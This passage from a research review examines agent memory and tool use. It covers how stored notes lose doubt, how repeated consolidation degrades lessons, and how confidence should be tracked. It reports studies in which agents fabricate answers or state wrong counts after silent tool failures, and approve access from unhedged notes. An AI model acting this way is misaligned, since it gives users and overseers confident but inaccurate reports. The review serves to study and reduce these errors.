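Kwon also tested which feature of the labelled version helped. Adding an unrelated sentence to the bracketed version made it the longest version, but didn't preserve any more of the doubt. The labels themselves raised the doubt's survival rate by 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. Stating the doubt in full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet, so a format that works for one model may not work for another. The labelled version did badly when sources disagreed. If Sam says Oslo and the staff directory lists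 Bergen, a single SOURCE line has to hold both.

The overall advantage of labels is fairly well supported within this set-up, since it also appeared in a word-matching check that used no model and in 50 notes that Kwon labelled by hand. But one person wrote all the claims, both models belong to the same family, and the memory had very little space. An earlier set of ten claims, all about office work, showed no clear effect. Outside agent memory, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, like Sam's "I think", while formal hedges became relatively more prominent.

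### Merging experiences into lessons

Many agents also consolidate what they store, rewriting many experiences into fewer, more general memories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using lessons about how to solve tasks. Such lessons differ from a remark about a colleague, but the researchers could make sure the original material was correct, so any errors had to come from the rewriting.

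Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions to the same puzzles, one at a time, and had it revise its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of them using those lessons. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but according to their main text and figure, 54% is roughly the share it still solved, so it failed on about 46%.

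When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 10 and 50 repetitions, so the solutions were not at fault. Long prompts were not the cause either, as padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. To check for luck, the researchers repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point fall is a safer estimate of the damage than the fall from 100%. The researchers had chosen the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model can fail a puzzle on the second try even without a faulty memory.

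Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which the lessons went wrong:

- **Misgrouping.** The model merged experiences that did not belong together. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually collected examples of all six puzzle types, but only after seeing 568 examples. When it had to consolidate at every step, it often combined different types in one lesson.
- **Interference.** The model dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Zhang, in the web summary *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, quotes a lesson that a heat source "MAY BE NECESSARY" to change the state of a substance. This misleads an agent that has to freeze something. The hedge survived, but the condition that made the lesson useful did not.
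- **Overfitting.** When the model saw only one family of puzzles, its lessons worked for exact repeats and failed on small variations. In another entry on Zhang's page, a lesson about recolouring the largest object mentioned "max size" in round 1. By round 50 it referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer tells the solver what to measure.

A further experiment restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its memory.

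| What happened at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| It kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but their results give at least as much reason to blame the influence of old lessons on new ones. Forbidding rewrites while the old lessons stayed in view gained 7 points, and hiding those lessons gained another 20. An early mistake can therefore spread even if nobody edits the note that contains it.

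Memory did help in many of these tests. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records in its prompt, and between 58% and 85% with lessons, depending on which of four consolidation methods produced them. Lessons occasionally beat raw records. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, at most 70% with raw records, and 74% with lessons from a method called ACE.

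The gains from lessons often faded as the updates continued. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as without memory. Recent models that managed their own memory also declined after early gains. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%. A developer who tests an agent after a few dozen updates could easily conclude that its memory works and miss the later decline.

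### Finding and using the note

Memory systems usually find notes by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon trained a simple classifier on such embeddings, and it separated hedged notes from unhedged ones perfectly, so the embeddings still contain the doubt. But the doubt has little influence on which note the system returns, because similarity search mostly matches the subject. "Dana may be moving to Oslo" and "Dana is on the Oslo team" are both good matches for a question about where Dana works.

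Kwon tested how five models act on such a note by giving them one about Alice, who had only viewer access, and asking them to approve or refuse her requests. When the note described her as an administrator without hedging, each model approved 81% of the requests. Adding that the claim came from a user made no real difference to four of the models but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals to 47%. Adding a false reference to a "system of record" left every model's rate at 81%. When the note included the word "probably", the two Claude models approved no requests, while the other three approved between 24% and 40%.

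So the models' responses depended mostly on how certain the note sounded, and little on its source. Losing Sam's name may not change what the assistant does next, but it leaves nobody knowing whom to ask. Keeping a hedge is not always enough either, since four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. When explaining these approvals, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the weak wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did but approved the request anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 discounted hearsay almost completely. These rates come from a few hand-built scenarios with fixed outputs, so they can't predict how often an agent in real use would make the same mistake.

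### Telling its own words from the user's

An agent might avoid some of these errors if it could remember which claims it had made up. Psychologists call this ability in humans reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. For each item, a model either received a pair of words and had to copy the second, or received only the first and had to supply the second. It was then asked whether it had been given the second word or had supplied it, and how confident it was.

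When asked straight away, all six models recognized every word they had just written. In the second experiment, the models went through a whole list of pairs before being asked about the source of any word. Averaged over all conditions, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the words they had received and 48% of the words they had generated. Without corrective feedback, the figures were 76% and 38%, so they attributed 62% of their own words to the outside source.

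A model that can't tell its own words from the user's and usually answers "outside" would produce this pattern even if it remembered the user's words no better than its own. Ranjan and colleagues found that, without feedback, most of the models had almost no ability to separate the two sources, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. For a memory system, the bias toward "outside" matters more than its cause, because it makes an agent's own guesses look like things it was told.

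The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. After the delay, it depended mostly on which model was answering, and it had no measurable relation to correctness once the researchers controlled for other factors. With feedback on the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying sources, but its confidence was worse than chance at predicting which of its answers were correct (AUROC 0.34). The tests used isolated words and fairly small models, so the numbers may not carry over to whole sentences or stronger agents. However, the models still had the conversation in their context, and an agent has less information when it reads a note months later that doesn't record who wrote it.

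### How one inference comes to look like several sources

Suppose the assistant infers from the note about Oslo that Dana will need a desk there, and books one. The booking system sends a confirmation, "Desk 14, Oslo: Dana", which the memory system stores. A week later Sam's colleague asks where Dana works. The assistant finds the merged note, the staff list and the desk booking, and answers "Oslo" with great confidence. All three records go back to Sam's remark, though they seem to come from a conversation, a document and a separate computer system. The assistant would have produced the list and the booking even if Dana had never left Bergen, so they add no evidence that she moved.

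Several papers describe versions of this loop. In *KEEPER* (2026), the simplest version is a wrong claim that persists each time an agent rewrites its memory. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a web service time out several times, stores "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on. The fault may have been temporary, but the agent can't find out without trying the service again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a longer loop, which they call "error reproduction", where a faulty lesson shapes what the agent does and the agent then draws the same lesson from the record of its actions. Deleting the original note would not end this loop, because the agent can write it again from that record.

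Researchers have measured most of the links separately. In HaluMem's shorter histories, memory systems stored between 19% and 55% of the assistant's false, unconfirmed statements, and in the extended ones MemOS stored 71%. The word-pair experiment shows that models often mistake their own output for something they received, and Kwon's access tests show that agents act on flat notes whatever their source. Zhang and colleagues found that models write worse new lessons when they can see old ones. Wang and colleagues tested a memory design that stores only past attempts and their outcomes, and writes fresh guidance for each task. It had the highest overall success rate of the designs they compared. That is what one would expect if stored lessons reproduce errors, but fresh guidance could also help by fitting the task better.

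The evidence is weakest for the last step, from repetition to belief. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that in simulated social media feeds, some models rated statements as more true if they had seen them before, by almost one point in one case, but GPT-5-nano showed no such effect. The models in that study saw the same statement again, whereas the assistant sees a note, a list and a booking that look independent, which could well be more persuasive. So it is still an inference that an agent grows more confident in a claim as its own restatements accumulate. None of these studies followed a single guess through the whole loop and recorded the agent's stated confidence before and after.

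## How can a stored memory keep an accurate level of confidence?

To keep a stored memory's confidence accurate, the memory system has to store the grounds for that confidence along with the number, and recalculate the number as time passes and evidence arrives. A number alone, as in "lives in Bergen, 95%", reflects only what the agent knew when it stored the note, and a later reader can't tell where the number came from or what ought to change it.

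### What the record has to contain

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list what a system should save with each memory, including its source, time, supporting evidence, confidence level and update history, and how the text was transformed. They also want the system to keep raw observations separate from extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. The table applies a simplified version to a user who tells the travel-booking assistant where she lives.

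| Field | Example | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The user lives in Bergen | Someone can check whether it is true |
| Source | The user | People are usually right about their own address |
| Observed or inferred | Observed: she said so | A guess from a delivery address would deserve less confidence |
| Date | 3 March 2025 | She may have moved since |
| Evidence | Link to her message | The reader can see her exact words |
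| History | Stored at 95%, unchanged since | The reader can see what caused each later change |

Links between notes also help keep confidence accurate. If the assistant infers her nearest airport from her city and she then moves, a link from the airport note to the city note lets the system reconsider both. Without the link, the system would correct the city but keep booking flights from Bergen.

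Few systems store all this. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems. All seven at least partly supported tracing how notes are written and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts or checked notes against evidence. The team rated the systems without an independent second coder, so individual ratings are open to dispute.

### Ageing and confirming a note by hand

Suppose that statements like the user's are true 95% of the time when the assistant stores them, and that each month 3% of such users change city. If we ignore the small chance that a wrong note becomes right because someone moves to the city it names, the probability that the note is still true after $t$ months is

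$$p_t = 0.95 \times 0.97^{t}.$$

After twelve months, this gives a confidence of about 0.66. Although the assistant has seen no evidence against the claim, about a third of such notes would be wrong by then.

The user then forwards a new invoice with a Bergen home address. Suppose such an invoice is nine times likelier to turn up if she still lives there than if she doesn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by nine. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

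$$\frac{0.66}{0.34}\times 9 \approx 17.4, \qquad p=\frac{17.4}{18.4}\approx 0.95.$$

Suppose the memory system finds, instead of an invoice, a trip plan in which the assistant wrote "Home: Bergen". The assistant copied this from its own note, so the plan is equally likely to contain it whether or not she has moved. The odds are multiplied by one, and the probability stays at 66%. A system that treated the plan as independent evidence would raise the probability to 95%, and a second such plan would raise it above 99%. The source and evidence fields exist largely to prevent this error.

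The date of the evidence also matters. If the invoice dates from two months after the original message, it confirms where the user lived then, but the user may have moved in the ten months since. Raising the confidence for the invoice first, and then lowering it for those ten months, gives 73% instead of 95%.

These results depend on numbers that a developer would have to estimate. Confidence in the note would fall to 84% after a year if 1% of users moved each month, and to 51% if 5% did. The developer could estimate the moving rate by asking a sample of users whether notes of a known age are still true. The same answers would test calibration. The factor of nine is harder to estimate, because someone has to judge whether the new evidence came from a different source.

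### Checking a claim against its source

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MAC, a system that scores each claim before storing it. One part of the score, called confidence, measures how closely the claim's wording matches something in the conversation. A-MAC compares the claim with each turn that may contain evidence and keeps the best match. It uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

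This should catch invented details, because no turn in the conversation will contain them. But matching words is a poor test of meaning. The note "Dana is moving to the Oslo team" shares six words, in order, with Sam's original remark, "I think Dana may be moving to the Oslo team," and the usual version of ROUGE-L gives 0.71. If Sam had said, "Dana is not moving to the Oslo team," all seven words of the note would match and the score would rise to 0.93. The formula also doesn't exclude the assistant's own turns, so a claim the assistant made up earlier could get a perfect score.

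A-MAC adds this confidence to four other scores, for expected usefulness, novelty, recency and type of information, and stores the claim if the weighted total passes a threshold. A weakly supported claim can therefore be stored because it looks useful. The researchers tested whether A-MAC stored the memories that a benchmark had marked as worth keeping. Its F1 score, which combines the share of stored memories that were wanted with the share of wanted memories that were stored, was 0.583. Removing confidence lowered the F1 score by only 0.015, while removing the type of information lowered it by 0.107. The researchers did not test whether the confidence score was calibrated, and nothing in the formula suggests that it would be.

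The system in *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) comes closer to the record in the table. It stores every item with its origin, an unchangeable timestamp and a link to its evidence. It keeps facts taken directly from sources separate from inferences, which it can revise, and it adds a correction next to the old value instead of overwriting it. When it answers a question, it may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if it can't find support.

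Zhu and Wu overstate this rule's effect when they claim it makes fabrication structurally impossible. The software can guarantee that the system opened Sam's remark before citing it, but a language model still has to judge whether "may be moving" supports "is moving". The links at least let a person check that judgment.

The system also returns a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. It searches three kinds of memory, gives each search its own confidence, and combines them, but Zhu and Wu do not explain how it calculates or combines the confidences. They measured the accuracy of the answers, which was 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two benchmarks of questions about long conversations. They list calibration as future work. They also did not test the system with any of its three memories removed, so the results don't show how much the careful record-keeping contributed.

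### When agreement between notes counts as support

A memory system can also judge a note by the other notes it retrieves. *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides whether an agent should use the memories it retrieves, based on their relevance to the question, their reliability and how risky the topic is.

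The reliability signal is a measure of agreement. The controller averages the similarity $\bar s$ between pairs of relevant memories and reduces it according to the share $\phi$ of pairs that contradict each other:

$$R=\bar s\,(1-\phi)^2.$$

If there are fewer than two relevant memories, $R$ is set at 0.5. The formula has no term for where a memory came from. In the case of Dana's transfer, the merged note, the staff list and the desk booking don't contradict one another, so if their average similarity were 0.8, they would score 0.8, although all three go back to Sam's guess. A single message from Dana herself would score 0.5.

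The controller turns its three signals into vectors (lists of numbers) and merges them. Confidence, $C$, is the length of the merged vector. Consistency, $\alpha$, is the similarity between the merged vector's direction and that of the relevance vector. Despite its name, $\alpha$ does not measure whether the memories are consistent with each other. The final score is $C(0.3+0.7\alpha)$. Confidence and consistency largely overlap, with a correlation of 0.90 in the researchers' tests. Average consistency was 0.950 for correct decisions and 0.946 for incorrect ones. The researchers reply that the signals are separate in the sense that an auditor can read each on its own, but a difference of 0.004 would hardly help an auditor tell correct decisions from incorrect ones.

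A deeper problem is that the controller lowers its confidence when the topic is risky, such as medicine or law. High stakes are a good reason to require more confidence before acting, but they don't make a claim less likely to be true. If a note about a drug and a note about a restaurant have equally good evidence, they should have the same probability but different thresholds for acting on them. The controller's final score mixes evidence with stakes, so it can't be read as a probability.

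The controller was tested on models given a memory that contained both right and wrong answers to each question. With the whole memory in the prompt, a small Gemma 4 model gave false answers to 53% of questions. The controller reduced this to 23.3%, about the same as the 23.0% without any memory, so it prevented the damage but gained nothing from the correct answers. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it cut false answers on high-risk topics from 10.7% to zero on one benchmark by making the system abstain, and from 2.7% to 1.3% on another. It chose correctly whether to adopt or reject a memory 61.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% for always making the more common choice. None of these tests measured how well calibrated the confidence score was.

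### Raw records or distilled notes

The safest way to preserve Sam's "I think" is to keep his message. But reading old messages for every question takes time and money, so TierMem, the system described in *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), stores the full conversation in unchangeable pages and writes short summaries that link back to them. A small language model called a router checks whether the summaries that match a question are enough to answer it. If the user asks whether a snack is safe and the summary only mentions "dietary preferences", the router should send the agent back to the page that records her severe peanut allergy.

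The results on LoCoMo show what each option costs.

| | Questions answered correctly | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, with raw pages when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

The paper reports that the router saves 54% of input tokens, but this leaves out the tokens the router reads. Including those, as in the table, the saving is 46%. When the router went back to the raw record, the links raised the share of questions the system answered correctly from 77.5% to 81.7%.

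TierMem doesn't give memories a confidence score. Its router makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to check the raw pages, and was trained on examples where the summary failed and the raw pages gave the right answer. It caught 72% of such cases in the test, but going by the published scores, only about 28% of its checks were necessary. This trade-off is reasonable if a wrong answer is worse than a delay of a few seconds. A developer who wanted to adjust it would need a probability, and the tests covered only routing decisions and answers.

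Most tests of memory cover short histories. For *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) wrote facts about invented users' lives, with the dates between which each was true, and then had a model turn them into chats and emails. For six users, the histories ran for nine weeks. A system that kept its notes within a fixed size correctly answered 96% of questions about the earliest material after three weeks but only 72% after nine, because it had deleted old notes to make room. A system that kept every distilled record and searched by similarity fell from 89% to 70%, as newer records on the same subjects crowded the old ones out of the search results.

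The full transcript lost almost none of the early material. Spencer also built a layered system, with a permanent store of sourced facts and a shorter set of notes on top. After nine weeks, it was more accurate than the transcript according to one judging model and less accurate according to another, at about half the reading cost. This evidence is limited because the test covered only six invented users, and Spencer has a stake in the result, having released the layered design as a software library. Still, the results fit TierMem's finding that distilled notes make information cheaper to find, while the raw record makes it possible to check the notes.

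The layered system also shows that a memory system can be accurate without having calibrated confidence. It was the most accurate memory system in the nine-week test, but it declined to answer only 8 of 972 questions. Of its 132 errors, 124 were specific false statements given with no sign of doubt. A second judging model counted more errors but found much the same pattern.

### Deciding when a note is out of date

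An exact record of what a user said can still mislead, because "I live in Bergen" stays in the log after the user moves away. The agent needs a way to determine which statements are still true, either a fixed rule or a language model that reads the notes.

Fixed rules are simple and easy to test, but a single rate can't suit every fact. A-MAC's recency score halves about every 69 hours. That may be reasonable for deciding what to store after a conversation, but it is much faster than the 3% rule, under which confidence in a user's city takes nearly 23 months to halve. Confidence in an allergy may never need to decay, while "I'm at the airport" is useless by the next day. Rates therefore have to depend on the kind of fact, which means someone has to sort the facts by kind.

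Spencer's systems used language models to sort facts by permanence, and they put 120 of 161 facts (75%) in the expected class. In one case, a model filed a permanent allergy under current health, and the replacement rule, working as designed, then overwrote it with a passing cold. Sorting errors would do similar harm in a system that lowers confidence as memories age. Confidence in an allergy filed with addresses would drop from 95% to 66% in a year, and the assistant might stop mentioning it to airlines.

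Leaving the whole decision to a model avoids rigid categories. A model can interpret "back in Bergen for good" as cancelling an earlier move, which a monthly rate can't do. But it first has to detect that a decision is needed. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, TierMem scored 84.6% when it always used raw pages, 75.6% with summaries and 74.4% with the router. The router did no better than summaries, probably because an outdated summary looks complete. If the summary gives a city, there is no obvious sign that the router should check the raw pages.

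A sensible design uses a model to identify the kind of fact and judge whether two statements concern the same thing, and uses arithmetic to adjust confidence as the memory ages. The developer can then check each part separately. None of these studies compared such a hybrid with a system that relies on a model for every judgment, so the case for it rests on how the errors arise.

Conflicting evidence should also adjust a memory's confidence. Suppose the invoice after twelve months shows an address in Oslo, which is nine times more likely if the user has left Bergen than if she still lives there. Dividing the odds by nine lowers confidence in the Bergen note from 66% to 18%. A rule that always keeps the newest statement would replace Bergen with Oslo and discard the remaining doubt, although the invoice might have gone to her office. A-MAC keeps the claim with the higher total score, but that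 score also counts usefulness and novelty, so it can discard the better-supported claim. Zhu and Wu keep both versions but leave to future work how to choose between them, including when to ask the user.

Keeping both versions can also confuse the reader. In Spencer's tests, systems answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly when the current note mentioned the old value in a sentence, such as "lives in Oslo, previously Bergen". With separate dated entries for each value, they answered 72 correctly, because the outdated entries became visible again.

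Low confidence is also a weak reason to delete a note. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that a memory system estimate the long-term value of each addition or deletion, and separately estimate how uncertain that value is. The system would then hold back from deletions it is unsure about, because they can't be undone. They present this as a way to frame the problem, not as a working algorithm. In the Bergen case, this approach would favour keeping the note at 18% confidence. The note still explains why last year's flights left from Bergen, and if the Oslo address turns out to be an office, the assistant can restore the old claim with its evidence intact.

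## When do tool results make an agent overconfident?

An agent becomes overconfident when it treats a tool result as stronger evidence than it is. The factor of nine for the invoice in the Bergen example is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Likelihood ratios also measure the strength of evidence from web pages and program outputs.

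Suppose an agent is 50% confident that a museum in Lisbon opens on Mondays, and 50% confident that a program it wrote is correct. It searches the web for the museum's hours and runs tests on the program. With invented but plausible rates, the results should change its confidence as follows.

| Result | Appears if the claim is true | Appears if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
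| A page supports the claim | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 69% |
| No page supports it | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 14% |
| The program passes the tests | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 91% |
| The program fails them | 2% | 90% | 0.02 | 2% |

The supporting page is fairly weak evidence because a search on a false claim often finds a page that seems to support it too, such as an old timetable or another museum's opening hours. An agent that moves from 50% to 95% after reading the page is acting as if searches supported fewer than 5% of false claims, but they support 40%. Passing the tests justifies more confidence because few wrong programs pass.

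The confidence a result justifies also depends on how confident the agent was beforehand. If it started at 20%, the page justifies only 36% and the tests 71%. A second supporting page would raise confidence in the museum claim from 69% to 84% if its author had checked the claim independently, but would add nothing if the author had copied the first page.

### A pilot study of search and code

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of tool affects overconfidence. It distinguishes evidence tools, such as web search, which return outside information that may be wrong, from verification tools, such as a Python interpreter, which return the deterministic result of running something. The tests used these two examples.

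The pilot used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, in three configurations. In the first, the model answered from its own knowledge. In the second, the researchers included instructions for using a tool in the prompt. In the third, they trained the model to use the tool by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The tool was search for factual questions and code for mathematics.

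The main measure was the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three configurations. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, because each configuration would otherwise have its own set of mistakes. Each table cell gives the results for no tool, the prompted tool and the trained tool, in that order.

| | Accuracy | Confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
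| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 |

With search, the model became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. On all three benchmarks, it was less confident in its wrong answers when it used code.

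However, confidence on wrong answers doesn't fully measure calibration. An agent that said 95% about everything and was right 95% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence on wrong answers would still be 0.95. Xuan and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 for the trained search agent on Natural Questions. They give no ECE for the model without search, but if it was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72. By this estimate, search improved calibration on Natural Questions and left it roughly unchanged on HotpotQA.

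The prompted code agent looks worse by the same estimate. On MATH-500, its confidence fell but its accuracy fell further, so the gap grew from about 0.34 to 0.43. The trained code agent did better on that benchmark, with an ECE of 0.15. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, its ECE was 0.69, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Is the kind of tool to blame?

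Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in feedback. A faulty program often crashes or produces an error message, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent can mistake getting results for having support for its answer. It may also assume that searching was enough of a check.

The pilot can't separate this explanation from several others. It used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, and the two trained agents had different training recipes. Even without a tool, the model gave its wrong mathematical answers about 97% confidence, which left almost no room for a rise. The January 2026 preprint ran the pilot on only one model, and its limitations section leaves open how the effect changes with scale. A trained search agent with 7 billion parameters was overconfident too, with an ECE of 0.36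 on Natural Questions, but the preprint has no matching run without search.

A better test keeps the subject fixed and changes what the tool returns. *NOVA* (2026) did this with two 8-billion-parameter models answering factual questions. When it added passages that contradicted the correct one, the models stayed about as confident as before, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. Passages that were irrelevant, or relevant but unhelpful, also damaged calibration.

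Retrieval doesn't always inflate confidence, and its effect depends heavily on whether the search finds the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found worse calibration when none of ten passages contained the answer. But when the models had one helpful passage, they tended to be underconfident on most types of question.

Xuan and colleagues' own data support this. Their trained 3-billion-parameter agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for answers to 1,000 factual questions. It answered 34.8% correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. With a commercial web search, which the researchers describe as noisier, it answered 76.2% correctly, so even complete certainty on every question would have exceeded its accuracy by only 24 percentage points. The Wikipedia copy may have misled the agent partly because it was out of date, but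 its limited coverage could explain just as much.

The best evidence for the feedback explanation comes from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, then made one tool call go wrong. In one experiment, they kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the content of the reply. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained part of the data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it stated that the data was unavailable. The difference between the partial and unavailable conditions was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%).

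Whether a failure is visible in the output seems to matter more than whether the output is deterministic. Xuan and colleagues count database queries as verification tools because their output is deterministic, but so is a query that returns the same half of a table every time. Kaynar and colleagues measured wrong assertions instead of stated probabilities, so their experiment supports the visibility explanation only indirectly.

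### Confidence on browsing benchmarks

BrowseComp and similar benchmarks ask for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In *BrowseConf* (2025), two models stated confidence far above their accuracy on BrowseComp. The better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. The stated confidence still ranked answers well, with accuracy close to zero for answers below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average for answers above 95%.

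Some of the strongest models now exceed 90% accuracy on BrowseComp, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 harder questions for *LoHoSearch* from links between obscure Wikipedia pages. They measured calibration error for 11 models with the method of the Chinese-language benchmark *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), which uses five confidence bins instead of ten. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which approximates a model's average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

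| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 10% | 76% | 86% |

Three of these models got most answers wrong, so their high calibration errors suggest that they claimed high confidence. The two Claude models were also overconfident, but much less so. Zhao and colleagues instead take the high calibration errors as a sign of considerable uncertainty. The error values are rough because some models left out their confidence.

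The difficulty of the questions explains part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that a search agent answered correctly in several attempts, so an agent's usual level of confidence was likely to be too high for the rest. Also, every model in the comparison could search, so the results can't show how much of the overconfidence came from searching.

Confidence was still useful for choosing between answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 9% of the time with one attempt per question. Choosing the most confident of 16 attempts raised this to 24.6%, which also beat voting. At least one attempt was right on 38.3% of the questions, so the most confident answer was often wrong even when the model had found the right one.

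### When a failed call looks successful

A tool can return a wrong or incomplete result with no sign of a problem. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, defines a silent failure as one in which the call appears to succeed, the information is inadequate for the task, and the user or agent gets no proper warning. The next program may then use the faulty result as input and pass the error on.

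In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven failed silently on at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which in one case was 691 times too large.

They also built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. When the catalogue returned faulty results, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4%, although it was right 98.6% of the time when the catalogue worked. More capable models therefore don't necessarily avoid this error.

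Suppose the travel assistant asks how many Lisbon hotels offer free cancellation, and the API ignores that condition and returns all 120 hotels. That number would look plausible with or without the filter, so it is almost no evidence that the filter worked. The assistant can check by also asking for hotels without free cancellation. If it gets 120 again, the API can't have applied the filter both times, because the two counts add up to 240 and Lisbon has only 120 hotels.

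Dip and colleagues had the harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls, make these extra queries and warn the agent when the counts didn't add up. In runs with an earlier version of the check, agents' stated confidence averaged 1.00 when there was no fault and 0.43 after a warning, but they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Even 0.43 was probably too high, since only about 18% of the counts that agents without the check reported from the faulty catalogue were right.

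The agents often kept the same answer even when they were less confident. When Dip and colleagues explicitly allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% (0% to 59% across the open models). When the harness withheld suspect counts, the rate was 1.7%, but that system mostly gave no answer under faults, and it missed faults that left the counts consistent with each other. On six new fault types, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

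Partial data is especially hard to catch. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A prompt telling agents never to make up data reduced wrong assertions across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help with partial data. The agent in the revenue case hadn't invented anything, so checking that its numbers came from the tool output wouldn't have caught the error either.

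It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps agents notice such failures. When Kaynar and colleagues switched it off in the same agents, wrong assertions rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covers 1,920 trials, reports that reasoning models noticed fewer tool failures than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning and ordinary models were trained separately, so differences in training may explain the conflicting results. Both studies found that agents handled failures better when the tool returned an explicit error.

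### Tests that check the wrong thing and outputs the agent misreads

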